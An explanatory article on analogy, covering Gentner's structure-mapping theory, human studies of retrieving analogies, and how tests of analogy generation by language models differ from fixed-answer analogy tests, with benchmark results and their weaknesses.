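# Analogy Generation by Large Language Models: What It Tests and How It Differs from Analogy Solving

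## What an analogy is and what making one involves

An analogy compares two things whose parts differ but relate to one another in the same way. Teachers use analogies to explain new ideas, scientists use them to guess how something unfamiliar works, and speakers use them to persuade. In recent years, people have also begun to get analogies from large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to written instructions. They can give the model an analogy puzzle to solve or ask it to make an analogy of its own. Psychologists had already studied analogy for decades, and many researchers who test language models use their terms.

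A standard example from school science compares the atom to a tiny solar system. An atom has light electrons around a small, heavy nucleus, much as the solar system has planets around a far heavier sun. A pupil who can picture planets orbiting the sun can use that to form a first picture of electrons orbiting a nucleus. Physicists replaced this model in the 1920s with a quantum one that has clouds of electron density instead of orbits, but many schools still teach the orbits first.

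In the analogy between the atom and the solar system, the atom is the target, which needs explaining, and the solar system is the source, the familiar thing used to explain it. Many papers call the source the "base". The mapping is the pairing of the nucleus with the sun, electrons with planets, and the nucleus's pull on an electron with the sun's pull on a planet.

The atom and the solar system share relational similarity, a likeness in how their parts relate to one another. The parts themselves can look different, so it doesn't matter that a nucleus is not yellow like the sun or that an electron has no moons. Surface similarity is likeness in the objects themselves, or in wording or topic. Gentner and Markman (1997) give the example of a planet and a round ball, which have surface similarity and little else. They treat the difference between analogy and ordinary likeness as a matter of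 degree. Our solar system and another star's planetary system have both kinds of similarity, so comparing them is easy, but we learn less from it.

### Structure-mapping theory

Much of the later research builds on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983), which aimed to explain why people carry some facts from source to target and ignore others. Counting shared features does not explain this choice. Because only the doubling matters, "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4" is no better an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400", even though 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

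Gentner's theory first sorts a person's beliefs about the source into types of statement. An attribute concerns one object, such as "the sun is yellow". A relation concerns two or more, such as "the planet revolves around the sun". A higher-order relation connects whole statements, as in "the sun's attracting the planet *causes* the planet to revolve around it". Gentner then gives three rules for interpreting an analogy: drop the attributes, try to keep the relations, and, when there are many relations to choose from, prefer those that belong to a connected system.

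The pairing also has to be consistent, which Gentner and Markman divide into two conditions. One-to-one correspondence means that each element on one side has at most one partner on the other. If the sun goes with the nucleus, it cannot also go with an electron. Some elements may have no partner, as when the three electrons of a lithium atom are matched with the eight planets of the solar system. Parallel connectivity means that when two relations match, the things they relate must also match, in the same roles. Pairing "the planet revolves around the sun" with "the electron revolves around the nucleus" therefore requires pairing planet with electron and sun with nucleus.

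The preference for connected systems, which Gentner calls systematicity, is the part of the theory that does the most work. The sun is more massive than a planet, and it is also hotter than a planet. In form the two statements are the same. Yet people carry the first over to the atom and leave the second behind. Gentner's explanation is that mass belongs to a web of facts about force and motion, and heat does not. For the sun (s) and a planet (p) at distance R, the web is Newton's:

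F = G·mₛ·mₚ / R² = mₚ·aₚ = mₛ·aₛ

Here F is the force between them, G is a constant, m is mass and a is acceleration. Changing one quantity affects the others. If the attraction weakened, the planet would move farther out, and if the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would circle the planet. The equation does not include temperature. The atom has an equation of the same form, with electric charges in place of masses in the force term. The two differ slightly because mass both produces the force and resists it in the solar system, while in the atom charge produces the force and mass resists it. In both systems, though, the heavy body stays near the centre.

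Gentner's colleagues turned the theory into a program, the structure-mapping engine. As Gentner and Markman describe it, the program first pairs all matching statements, including pairs that contradict each other. It then groups the pairs into small consistent clusters and merges these into one or a few overall mappings, scoring deep systems above shallow ones. The program needs its facts in a formal code, and *FAME* (2023), a paper on a later mapping program, reproduces the code for the solar system and the atom. The solar-system list includes the temperatures of the sun and planet, but the atom's list has charges and no temperatures, so the sun's heat has nothing to pair with. Whoever wrote the lists had already done much of the work by choosing which facts to include. Turney (2008), in *The Latent Relation Mapping Engine*, avoided hand-coding by estimating relations from word patterns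 in a large body of text. Given little more than two lists of words, that program paired sun with nucleus and planet with electron.

A mapping can also add to what someone believes about the target. Once the shared system is in place, any statement that belongs to it in the source but is missing from the target becomes a candidate inference. The reasoner copies the statement to the target, replacing each object with its counterpart. A pupil who knows that the sun's pull keeps the planets in orbit can infer that the nucleus's pull does the same for electrons. Gentner and Markman stress that these inferences are guesses and need to be checked separately.

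Comparing an atom to the solar system can lead to a false conclusion. Planets attract one another by gravity, so a student who matches electrons to planets may infer that electrons also attract one another. Electrons repel one another because they all carry negative charge. *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics* (Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues, 2025) gives this error as a risk of teaching with the analogy.

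| In the solar system | Copied to the atom | True of the atom? |
|---|---|---|
| The sun attracts the planets | The nucleus attracts the electrons | Yes, though the force is electrical |
| The planets revolve around the sun | The electrons revolve around the nucleus | Only in the older orbit model |
| The sun is more massive than a planet | The nucleus is more massive than an electron | Yes |
| The sun is hotter than a planet | Nothing: heat plays no part in the system | – |
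| The sun is yellow | Nothing: an attribute | – |
| The planets attract one another | The electrons attract one another | No, they repel |

The false inference breaks none of the theory's rules. It is a relation, it belongs to the same system of forces as the true inferences, and it keeps the same matches between objects. Recognizing that it is false takes some knowledge of electrons, so an analogy can be structurally sound and still mislead. Gentner recognized this in 1983 and deliberately kept the structural rules separate from judgments of plausibility, because rules that allowed only what already seemed plausible would prevent analogies from telling people anything new.

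Learners do hold muddled beliefs of this sort, though their source is harder to establish. Taber (2013), in *Upper secondary students' understanding of the basic physical interactions*, asked 105 students in England matching questions about the atom and the solar system. When asked what attracts electrons to the nucleus, 24 named gravity and only 20 an electrical force. Just over half (56) thought there was any force between two electrons; 31 of them explained it as repulsion and 7 as gravity. The students came from academically selective or fee-paying schools, so a wider sample might well have done worse. But the study did not compare students who had learned the analogy with those who had not, so it cannot show that the analogy led students to believe gravity acts in the atom.

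A few students seem to have used the atom to understand the solar system, instead of the reverse. *When the analogy breaks down* (Taber, 2001) reports interviews in which students proposed that planets repel each other. One student suggested that the inner planets might shield the outer ones from the sun, an idea that came from "thinking about atoms". For these students the solar system was hardly the more familiar of the two, and a source has to be familiar before it can explain anything.

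### The steps of making an analogy

Gentner's (2025) encyclopedia article *Analogy* divides the process of making an analogy into retrieval, mapping and evaluation. A pupil who is told that the atom is like the solar system only has to map one onto the other and check the result. Someone making the analogy with only the atom in mind must first retrieve the solar system from memory, and people tend to fail at this step.

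People fail to think of analogies because what they recall depends mostly on surface similarity. Gentner describes a 2015 experiment by Trench and Minervino that used films the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Each participant read about a new situation analogous to one in a film and had to write a persuasive analogy about it. When the situation also resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants drew on the film, compared with 30% when only the relations matched. An atom has very little surface similarity to a solar system, so on this evidence most people would not think of the comparison unaided. Experts do better within their own field, perhaps because they have learned to store cases by their underlying relations.

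Evaluation comes after mapping. Gentner lists two general tests. The mapping must be structurally consistent, and its inferences must not contradict what is already known about the target. When the analogy has a goal, the inferences should also be relevant to that goal. The idea that electrons attract each other fails the second test. The idea that each electron has a partner planet of its own might pass both general tests and still be irrelevant to the goal of teaching chemistry.

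Often more than one source comes to mind, and someone has to choose between them. *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?*, a study of business problems, treats this choice as a separate step and calls it "matching", though "selection" is a plainer word. Selection compares how well different sources fit, while mapping establishes the fit of each one. Around 1904, for example, physicists had both a "plum pudding" model of the atom, with positive charge spread throughout, and a "Saturnian" one, based on the planet and its rings. When experiments showed some particles bouncing off atoms at steep angles, the model needed a small, dense centre, which a plum pudding lacks. Saturn and the sun are both heavy centres with small bodies around them, so the choice between those two depends more on what a class already knows.

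Surface similarity can also mislead people at this step. One example in the business study is a drone maker that plans to charge customers by the hour of flight. Rolls-Royce, which has charged airlines for jet engines by the hour of use, is a better source for this plan than a company that sells cheap razors and expensive blades. The razor company comes to mind first because both businesses involve a durable product and repeat payments, but it earns its profit on the blades, while the drone maker would have to pay for parts and upkeep. According to the same paper, laboratory studies of analogy have rarely tested this kind of choice because they usually give participants a single source.

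A written analogy also needs an explanation that a reader can follow. In *Teaching Through Analogies*, Barakat and Kochmar (2026) divide the work for a language model into finding a source, pairing the parts, writing the explanation and evaluating the whole. Their example is again the atom, with a third pair added that matches energy levels to orbital distances. Here the explanation has to make clear that a planet could orbit at any distance, while an electron's energy can take only certain values, because a list of pairs doesn't show a learner that difference.

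### Kinds of analogy

Researchers use the word "analogy" for tasks of very different size. A four-term analogy has the form "A is to B as C is to D", as in "planet is to sun as electron is to nucleus". To fill in the last word, a solver must find one relation in the first pair and apply it to the second. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the relation is authorship and the answer is George Orwell.

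Story analogies compare sequences of events. Lee and colleagues pair a story about missing a train but meeting a dear friend with one about getting injured but coming back stronger. The two share almost no words, but in each a misfortune leads to something good. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026), a study of how language models handle such stories, matches characters, goals and events by their type or function, so missing the train can correspond to getting injured because both are setbacks.

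The analogy between the atom and the solar system is explanatory, meaning that someone offers it to help another person understand the target. In a conference paper also titled *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner names explanatory analogies, such as those in scientific modelling, as the theory's chief focus. Some use a single relation, such as the carrying of supplies in "A red blood cell is like a truck." Others use a whole system of relations and may be right in some places and wrong in others. The four-term version of the atom analogy has a correct answer, but it leaves out what electrons do to each other, so a person or a program could complete it perfectly and still explain the atom badly.

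### Language models and familiar analogies

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable values called parameters, often many billions of them. Developers set these values by running the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and adjusting them so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment. Most developers then train this pretrained model further to follow instructions. *Analogy Generation by Prompting Large Language Models* (Bhavya, Xiong and Zhai, 2022), an early study of analogy generation, examines InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with this extra training. The largest variant of InstructGPT has 175 billion parameters.

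A prompt is the text that a user gives the model, such as "Explain Bohr's atomic model using an analogy." The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or fragment, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At zero, the model always picks the most likely option, so the same prompt should produce the same answer. At higher settings, it sometimes picks less likely ones, so one run might compare the atom to the solar system and the next to something else. Bhavya and colleagues tried temperatures of 0 and 0.85.

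Training on web text makes it hard to tell whether a model can reason by analogy. The comparison of atom and solar system is among ten standard science analogies that Bhavya and colleagues took from Turney's work, and it appears in many lessons. The Royal Society of Chemistry's teaching page *An analogy for the atom* lists the similarities and also the differences, including the fact that electrons repel each other while planets attract each other. A model trained on such pages could reproduce the mapping, and even the warning about electrons, without working out either. Bhavya and colleagues caution that their model may have memorised some of its analogies, and Gentner treats the same possibility as a key question in the dispute over whether language models reason by analogy. If a model answers the prompt about Bohr's atom with the solar system, the answer alone doesn't show whether the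 model matched one set of relations to another or repeated a comparison that occurred many times in its training text.

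## How generating an analogy differs from solving one

In analogy solving, a problem such as "planet is to sun as electron is to what?" has a keyed answer, which the solver picks from a list or supplies. Analogy generation starts from an open request, such as to explain the atom by comparing it to something familiar. The response is free text, and many different answers could be good. The two tasks call on different steps of analogy-making, and each has its own shortcuts for giving a good answer without comparing any relations.

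### Five tasks from one analogy

The table below shows the atom analogy as three solving tasks and two generation tasks. In one generation task, explanation, the model has both the target and the source and must say how they correspond. In the other, source finding, it has only the target. Bhavya and colleagues defined both generation tasks for language models in 2022.

| Task | What the solver has | What the solver produces | Steps tested | Chance score | What counts as right |
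|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among options | "Planet is to sun" and five other pairs | One choice | Comparing single relations | 1 in 5 | The keyed pair |
| Completing a four-term analogy | "Planet is to sun as electron is to" | One word | Mapping a single relation | Near zero | The keyed word or an accepted synonym |
| Aligning two lists | Four parts of the solar system, four of the atom | Four pairs | Mapping a system | 1 in 24 | The keyed pairs |
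| Explanation task | The atom and the solar system | A text | Mapping and explaining | None | Correspondences that a judge finds true and relevant |
| Source finding | The atom | A source, usually with an explanation | Retrieval, mapping, evaluation | None | A source that a judge finds fitting |

The chance score is what a solver would earn on average by answering at random. The four parts in one list can be paired with the four in the other in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, and only one is right, so random guessing scores about 4% if only complete alignments count. Some markers instead give credit for each correct pair. Each part then has a 1 in 4 chance of getting its proper partner, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Readers therefore need to know the marking rule to interpret an alignment score.

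Generation tasks have no chance score because nobody can list all the possible answers. If judges approve 70% of a model's analogies, that figure needs some other baseline. The baseline could be the share judges approve when people write the analogies, or when someone has shuffled the sources among the targets.

### Shortcuts when the answer is fixed

Suppose a test writer offers five ways to finish "planet is to sun as": electron is to nucleus, moon is to night, comet is to tail, star is to telescope, and rocket is to launch pad. The writer chose wrong options about space to tempt solvers who go by surface similarity, but that makes the right option the only one that isn't about space. A solver who has learned to pick the odd one out will answer correctly without considering how a planet relates to the sun.

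Many multiple-choice tests contain such clues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions with four options each, it was right 39% of the time, against 25% by chance. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, which lowers the chance score to 10%, but the trained model scored 41%. This may be because GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the wrong answers, and machine-written answers perhaps have a recognisable style. TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, had already been cut to two options per question after other researchers found an odd-one-out trick. Qwen3-4B scored 83% on the new version, against 50% by chance.

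None of these is an analogy test. The researchers also trained the model specifically to exploit clues in the options; without that training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw only the options. A model that can see the question may ignore those clues. The finding is a good reason to run an analogy test with the questions hidden, but it doesn't show how much of any published analogy score comes from clues.

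Chandak and colleagues also compared choosing an answer with producing one, using the model Qwen2.5-7B on a single set of mathematics problems. Agreement between the model's multiple-choice marks and the correctness of its free answers was only 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. In 85% of the mismatches, the model picked the right option for a problem that it could not solve unaided.

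Removing the answer options removes the clues they contain, but a solver can still rely on word association. "Electron" and "nucleus" occur together in so many texts that a solver could complete "planet is to sun as electron is to" from the last few words alone. One way to check for this is to add a second item, "planet is to solar system as electron is to", where the answer is "atom". Because both items end in the same words, a solver who ignores the first half will give the same answer to both and get at least one wrong.

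Word association helps less when the task is to align two lists, because the words within each list tend to be related anyway. But a solver can still match parts by kind. In the lists "sun, planet, gravity, solar system" and "nucleus, electron, electrical attraction, atom", gravity and electrical attraction are both forces, and the solar system and the atom are both whole systems. Pairing these reduces the 24 possible alignments to two before the solver has to consider what orbits what. Longer lists with several parts of the same kind would be a better test.

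### What free text removes and what it adds

A model that has to write an analogy has no answer options to compare and no half-finished sentence to complete. But free text has its own weaknesses, most obviously that a fluent explanation can seem to contain a mapping when it doesn't.

For example, in the physics-education study by Sirnoorkar and colleagues, students in a large American physics course in spring 2024 had to explain the Morse potential curve. This graph shows the energy of two bonded atoms at different distances. The atoms attract each other when they are far apart and repel each other when they are too close, so the energy is lowest somewhere in between. One chatbot explained this through two friends playing tug-of-war who find "the perfect spot" where both are happy. The analogy has counterparts for the atoms, the force and the energy, and a rope can pull two players together.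 But nothing in tug-of-war pushes them apart when they get close, so the analogy lacks the repulsion that gives the curve its low point. A reader who already knows the physics may fill in the missing repulsion without noticing.

People make the same sort of mistake. One student in the study compared the curve to the plot of a story and matched the climax to the point where "potential energy peaks", although the curve dips there. The researchers reasonably counted both texts as analogies, because they wanted to know how often analogies appeared, not how sound they were.

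The explanation task is also weak because the instruction "explain how the atom is like the solar system" presupposes that the two correspond. A solver that can find something to say about any two things will do well if every pair is a good one. Researchers could include some pairs that don't correspond, such as the atom and a plate of spaghetti, and see whether the solver objects.

In source finding, the solver also chooses what it is tested on. Asked to explain the atom, a model can repeat the textbook comparison to the solar system. It can pick a source so close to the target that hardly any relations have to carry over from one field to another. It can also invent a source to fit, such as a village where everyone must walk around the well at a fixed distance. The invented village may match the atom perfectly, but a learner knows it no better than the atom, and the model can invent it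 without retrieving a known case.

This freedom makes marking difficult. In the InstructGPT study by Bhavya and colleagues, the answer key gave artificial selection (the breeding of plants and animals) as the source for natural selection. The model gave that answer to one prompt, but to another it gave a sieve that separates the fit from the unfit, which the researchers also accepted as valid. Exact-match marking would have counted the sieve as wrong, even though it comes from a domain much more distant from natural selection than breeding is.

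Chandak and colleagues recommend marking free answers by answer matching, in which one model answers the question without options and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. On the mathematics problems, a matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly (0.97) with a rule-based checker. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, reached only 0.72 when judging answers without a reference. But the method works only for questions specific enough to have one right answer, such as "Planet is to sun as electron is to", and not for "explain the atom using an analogy".

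The same researchers mention a task where matching is the wrong way to check an answer: drawing any network of points and lines that contains a loop. Looking for the loop is simpler than comparing the drawing with someone else's. Source finding also has many right answers, but a judge has no equally simple check for a good analogy.

Generating an analogy is not necessarily harder than solving one. Chandak and colleagues argue that picking out a correct answer is easier than producing one, which is convincing when the same question is asked with and without answer options. But source finding asks a different question from any of the solving tasks, and it has far more acceptable answers. Someone who has memorised one comparison for the atom can pass a source-finding test and still be unable to align two unfamiliar lists. Someone else might correctly match the sun to the nucleus and the planets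 to the electrons, but never have thought of the solar system unprompted.

### Recognising and producing analogies in people

Psychologists have seen this second pattern in people since at least 1980. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker in which a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue they pass through, and weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

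The source was a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not under a small one, so the general splits the army into small groups and sends them down different roads at the same time. In one experiment, 27 students memorised this story along with two irrelevant ones, as part of what looked like a memory test, and then tried the tumour problem. The experimenters told 12 of them that one of the stories might give them a hint, and 11 (92%) found the solution. Of the 15 who weren't told this, 3 (20%) found it. Two of those three gave only partial solutions and said they hadn't considered the stories, so perhaps only one of the 15 had made the connection. In the earlier experiments, fewer than 10% of people solved the problem without the story.

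Both groups recalled about the same amount of the general's story, averaging 32 and 34 of its 43 points. The unadvised students remembered the story and could presumably have used it, but they did not think to. The result was less extreme in a follow-up with 37 students and no irrelevant stories, where 43% found the solution before getting the hint and 76% had found it by the end. Some of these students had started on the tumour problem before they read the story, and they were no more likely than the others to notice the connection.

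These were small groups working on one problem, and the analogy isn't perfect, because the general is protecting the army while the doctor is protecting the tissue around the target. Still, the pattern has held up. According to Pedone et al. (2001), about 10% of participants in the 1980 experiments and their 1983 sequel typically solved the problem without a story, about 30% solved it with one, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint.

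Another of the 1980 experiments comes closer to generation. Gick and Holyoak gave 45 students the general's problem without its ending and asked for solutions. Twenty-two of them thought of splitting the army. Gick and Holyoak then encouraged all the students to use the general's problem to solve the tumour problem, but only 9 of those 22 (41%) solved it, compared with 76% of people who had read the finished story in an earlier experiment. The students had proposed about three plans each for the general, which may have made the useful one harder to pick out. Some had also not specified that the groups must attack at the same time, though Gick and Holyoak could not show that this made a difference.

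How well people understand the source seems to matter. In the 1983 experiments, some participants read two stories with the same solution and described what they had in common. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) report that people who wrote better descriptions were more likely to apply the solution to the tumour problem. The business study *Can LLMs Aid Analogical Reasoning for Strategic Decisions?* later extended these experiments by supplying two rival sources.

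In *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer*, Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus (1993) distinguished the kind of similarity that reminds people of a story from the kind that makes the story useful. Thirty students at MIT read 32 short stories. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk called Karla and misses because the arrows have no feathers. Karla offers the hunter some of her feathers, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at a hawk again.

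About a week later, the students read 18 new stories and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. Some of the new stories were analogies. The analogy to Karla's story was about a country whose neighbour fires missiles at it and misses. The country then sells the neighbour its computers, and the neighbour promises peace. Other stories were surface matches with a different plot, such as one in which an eagle gives a hunter feathers in return for a promise and is then shot with an arrow that carries them. A third group shared only the individual events. The students recalled the earlier story 78% of the time after reading a surface match, 44% after an analogy and 25% after a story that shared only events.

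The students then rated how well someone could draw conclusions about one story from the other, on a scale of 1 to 5. This time analogies scored much higher, at 4.40, than surface matches (2.80) or shared events (2.74). The students had mostly been reminded of stories that they themselves considered poor comparisons.

The rating instructions had warned students against "superficial" resemblances, which may have led them to the expected answer. Gentner and colleagues removed the warning in their second experiment and used separate raters, and they report that the raters still judged matches with shared relations to be sounder. In their last experiment, people choosing between possible matches could pick the one with the right relational structure. So they had stored the plot and could recognise it, even though it was a weak cue for recall.

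### When people choose their own sources

In all these experiments, success meant recalling a particular story the researchers had supplied. Blanchette and Dunbar (1998), in *Constraints on the production and evaluation of analogies*, thought people might do better with sources of their own. They asked participants to imagine that a campaign had hired them to write analogies for or against eliminating a government's budget deficit. In 20-minute sessions, individuals and groups produced 262 analogies. Of these, 71 (27%) used sources close to the topic, such as family budgets and mortgages. The other 191 (73%) used sources from quite different fields that shared an underlying structure with the deficit.

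This result can be reconciled with those for the hawk and the general because the percentages measure different things. Gentner and colleagues measured the share of stored stories that people recalled, while Blanchette and Dunbar measured the share of finished analogies that came from distant subjects. People know many more cases unrelated to budgets than related to them. Suppose someone knows 10 financial cases and recalls 3 of them, and knows 200 cases from other subjects and recalls 10. Then 10 of the 13 analogies, or 77%, come from outside finance, even though each financial case was six times as likely to be recalled.

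Participants may also have been repeating analogies from the news. According to Trench, Oberholzer and colleagues (2009), in *La Eficacia del Paradigma de Producción para Promover la Recuperación de Análogos*, Blanchette and Dunbar raised this possibility about a later version of the experiment. The Canadian deficit had been in the media for months, and participants in that version wrote 10.73 analogies each, 80% of them from other fields. Trench and colleagues repeated the task in Buenos Aires with ten less public topics, such as whether a researcher should destroy the last samples of the smallpox virus. Their 30 students wrote only 2.15 analogies per topic. The students had 15 minutes instead of 20, but that hardly explains a fivefold drop, so stock analogies may well have inflated the Canadian total. Yet 73.6% of the students' analogies still came from other fields, so repetition from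 the news can't fully explain why participants drew on other fields.

Trench and colleagues then combined the two designs. They had 70 students study ten stories for their underlying ideas, and later asked them to write persuasive analogies on topics that matched two of the stories. Students rarely used the matching story from a distant field, and used the one from a nearby field more often. Evidently, studying the stories for their structure and then being asked to write an analogy was not enough to bring a given distant story to mind.

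Trench and Minervino (2014), in *The Role of Surface Similarity in Analogical Retrieval*, tried to control both for sources that people make up on the spot and for the greater number of distant sources available. The experiment with *Jurassic Park* and other films, which also found an advantage for surface similarity, comes from this line of work. Minervino and Trench (2024), in *Surface matches prevail over distant analogs during retrieval*, addressed the objection that laboratory stories are too trivial for people to process deeply, and still found an advantage for surface matches. Expertise may explain some of the remaining conflict with studies of scientists and politicians at work. Goldwater, Gentner and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with their own generation task.

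People can produce distant analogies when asked, provided any source will do, but they are much worse at finding one specific distant source that would help. A prompt such as "explain the atom using an analogy" gives a language model the easier task. The prompt also states that an analogy is wanted, whereas the unadvised students working on the tumour problem were not told this.

The request alone can greatly affect how often analogies appear. When Sirnoorkar and colleagues' 839 students explained the Morse curve as if to a second grader, 323 of them (38%) used an analogy. When they had to explain it through an everyday interest of their own, 805 (96%) did. The second instruction came later in the same exercise, so practice may have helped a little. Chatbots given only the second-grader instruction used analogies in 806 of 839 explanations (96%). They offered analogies more readily than most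 of the students, but this count doesn't distinguish sound comparisons from flawed ones like the tug-of-war.

### What else could explain a good answer

Crediting a person or a model with analogical reasoning requires ruling out other ways of getting the same answer. The relevant alternatives depend on the task, and no single experiment is likely to exclude them all.

| Rival explanation | What would count against it |
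|---|---|
| Lucky guessing | A score well above chance over many items, under the same marking rule |
| Clues in the options | Success without options, or chance-level scores when the question is hidden |
| Word association | Different, correct answers to items that end in the same words |
| Surface similarity | Success when the answer that looks most alike is wrong |
| Recall of a known puzzle or analogy | Success with material that the solver cannot have met before |
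| Help from the task itself | Success without a hint, or without a supplied source |
| An easy or invented source | Success when the source must be familiar and from another field |
| Fluent writing | Explicit pairs that hold up, correct new inferences, and objections to bad pairs |
| Lenient marking | Judges who agree with one another and reject flawed analogies mixed in among the rest |

Recall is the hardest of these to rule out for a language model. Gick and Holyoak could ask their students whether they already knew the tumour problem, and they discarded the data of one who did. A model's training text is too large for anyone to read, and developers often keep it private. Recall also comes in degrees, because even if a particular sentence about atoms and planets is not in the training text, thousands like it may be.

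Wrong answers can also have more than one explanation. A solver may compare relations well but lack the relevant facts, such as that electrons repel each other. Gentner and colleagues raise this concern about problem-solving experiments, where participants may not know enough about a subject to recognise a good analogy in it. A model may also misread an unusual instruction, or give a sensible answer that the key doesn't include. For example, it would score zero for comparing natural selection to a sieve if the key accepted only artificial selection.

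## What fixed-answer tests and altered puzzles show

Most comparisons between language models and people use problems with fixed answers, which are easy to mark and give a score that anyone can check. On several well-known sets of these problems, the best models now match or beat ordinary people. Researchers still disagree about what such scores mean, and their longest-running dispute is about small puzzles made of letters.

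### Word pairs from a school exam

The SAT, a US college admissions exam, used to include analogy questions with five answer options. For example, "mason is to stone" might match "carpenter is to wood". In 2003, Turney and colleagues collected 374 of these questions, which became a standard test for language programs.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3 on the questions. They placed each option after the first pair and counted the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. GPT-3 scored above the estimated average for high-school students. Das and Balke (2025), in *From Prototypical to Relational*, repeated the test with newer models and found that GPT-4o scored far above the human average. Even the smaller models scored about as well as people.

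The SAT analogy questions are too easy to tell strong models apart, and a high score on them is weak evidence of reasoning. Researchers have shared the questions for more than twenty years, so recent models may well have been trained on them. Each question also depends on a single relation between two words, so word association can help.

### Questions with several good answers

Das and Balke then built a harder test of 1,210 questions in which every option is defensible. One question gives the pair Washington and the United States. The options are Seoul and South Korea, Moroni and Comoros, Kingstown and Saint Vincent, and Ottawa and Canada. Each option pairs a capital with its country, so the solver has to decide which is most like Washington and the United States in other ways.

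Das and Balke marked each answer against three alternative answer keys. Under the typicality key, the best answer is the pair that best exemplifies the relation. London and England, for example, exemplify "capital of" better than Ngerulmud and Palau. Under the context key, the best answer is the pair that Wikipedia describes in the most similar sentences. For both keys, a program turned text into vectors, lists of numbers that are close together when texts are similar in meaning.

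The shared-relations key is the closest of the three to Gentner's idea of analogy. For each pair, GPT-4.1 read Wikipedia sentences that mention both names and listed the relations between them, about five on average. The researchers removed duplicates and vague entries. GPT-4.1 then went through the relations in small groups and picked the most and least important in each group. The score of a relation is

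s = P(most important) − P(least important) + φ

where each P is the probability that the model picks the relation, and φ is a constant above 1 that keeps every score positive. To compare two pairs, the researchers multiplied the two scores of each relation that the pairs share and added up the products. Suppose "capital of" scores 2 for both pairs and "seat of government of" scores 1 for both. The total is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. The option with the highest total counts as correct.

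The table gives some of the scores for models that received only the question. Guessing would score 25% on each key.

| Model | Shared relations | Context | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.6% | 39.8% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 41.8% | 46.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.2% | 48.4% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.0% | 43.9% | 47.7% |

Das and Balke conclude that models rely on typicality and general resemblance and are poor at comparing finer relations. The models' written reasons for their choices are consistent with this, as they often cited geography or culture and left out the relations that determined the correct answer.

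This conclusion depends on the shared-relations key, which the Washington question shows can be doubtful. The key's answer is Seoul, while GPT-4.1 chose Ottawa, which is also the typical choice. But neither Washington nor Ottawa is the largest city in its country, whereas Seoul is. Someone who picked Ottawa for that reason would be comparing relations and would still be marked wrong. The scoring method also favors pairs that Wikipedia covers in more detail, because every score is positive and each extra shared relation raises the total.

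Das and Balke checked GPT-4.1's rankings against people's. The model's rankings agreed well with those of seven experts (0.79), and more closely than paid online workers' rankings did (0.56). But the check covered only 12 of the 584 pairs, all of them countries and capitals, and the experts already knew the research. It also compared rankings of the relations within a pair and did not test whether people would choose Seoul.

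It is also odd that GPT-4.1 scored only 30% on an answer key it had helped to make. Perhaps it can list relations but doesn't use them when it chooses an answer. When Das and Balke gave the models the relations of the first pair and told them to compare these with the relations of each option, GPT-4.1's score rose only to 31%. The best score under these instructions was 36%, from Llama 3 8B, one of the smaller models. It would be strange if that model were the best at comparing relations, so the scores may reflect something else. The evidence that models cannot compare relations is much weaker than the evidence that they prefer typical pairs, which is fairly good.

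### Choosing between stories

Story tests involve whole sequences of events. StoryAnalogy, from 2023, contains about 24,000 pairs of stories. The review *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) gives results for a version with four options. People chose correctly 85.7% of the time, ChatGPT 44.2% and GPT-3 35.8%. ChatGPT's score fell to 34.1% with one worked example and 33.1% with three.

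AnaloBench (2024) uses 340 pairs of analogous human-written stories. Models had to find a story's partner, either among a few candidates or in the whole collection, and they did worse as the stories got longer. Searching the whole collection is a little like finding a source for an analogy, except that the right story is certain to be there. The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores show early difficulties and are not a guide to current models.

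*Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (Inani, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) used 18 problems from the experiments that included Karla the hawk. In one, a teacher learns that the principal is getting a pay rise while the teachers get none, and sets fire to the principal's office in revenge. The solver then compares two stories about a sailor who wants time on land. In the first, the captain announces a holiday for himself alone, and the angry sailor blows up the captain's cabin. In the second, the sailor attacks the cabin out of impatience, and the captain announces the holiday afterwards. The two sailor stories have almost the same people and events, but only the first sailor is taking revenge.

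Each model answered every problem 100 times, with the correct story first in half the runs. GPT-4o was right 82% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 85%, about the same as people (84.7%). The smaller GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B scored 70% and 65%. Inani and colleagues then had each model write hints for itself before choosing. Every score rose, with Llama 3.1 70B reaching 91.5%, but the hints contained much of the reasoning needed to choose. In the example that the researchers print, the hint already explains that the first sailor acts from revenge, like the teacher, and that the second doesn't.

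A much simpler method did nearly as well. The researchers used BERT, an older and smaller language model, to turn each story into a vector, then picked the sailor-type story whose vector was closer to the original's. This was correct for 78% of the problems. A solver can therefore achieve most of the human score by comparing the overall wording of the stories.

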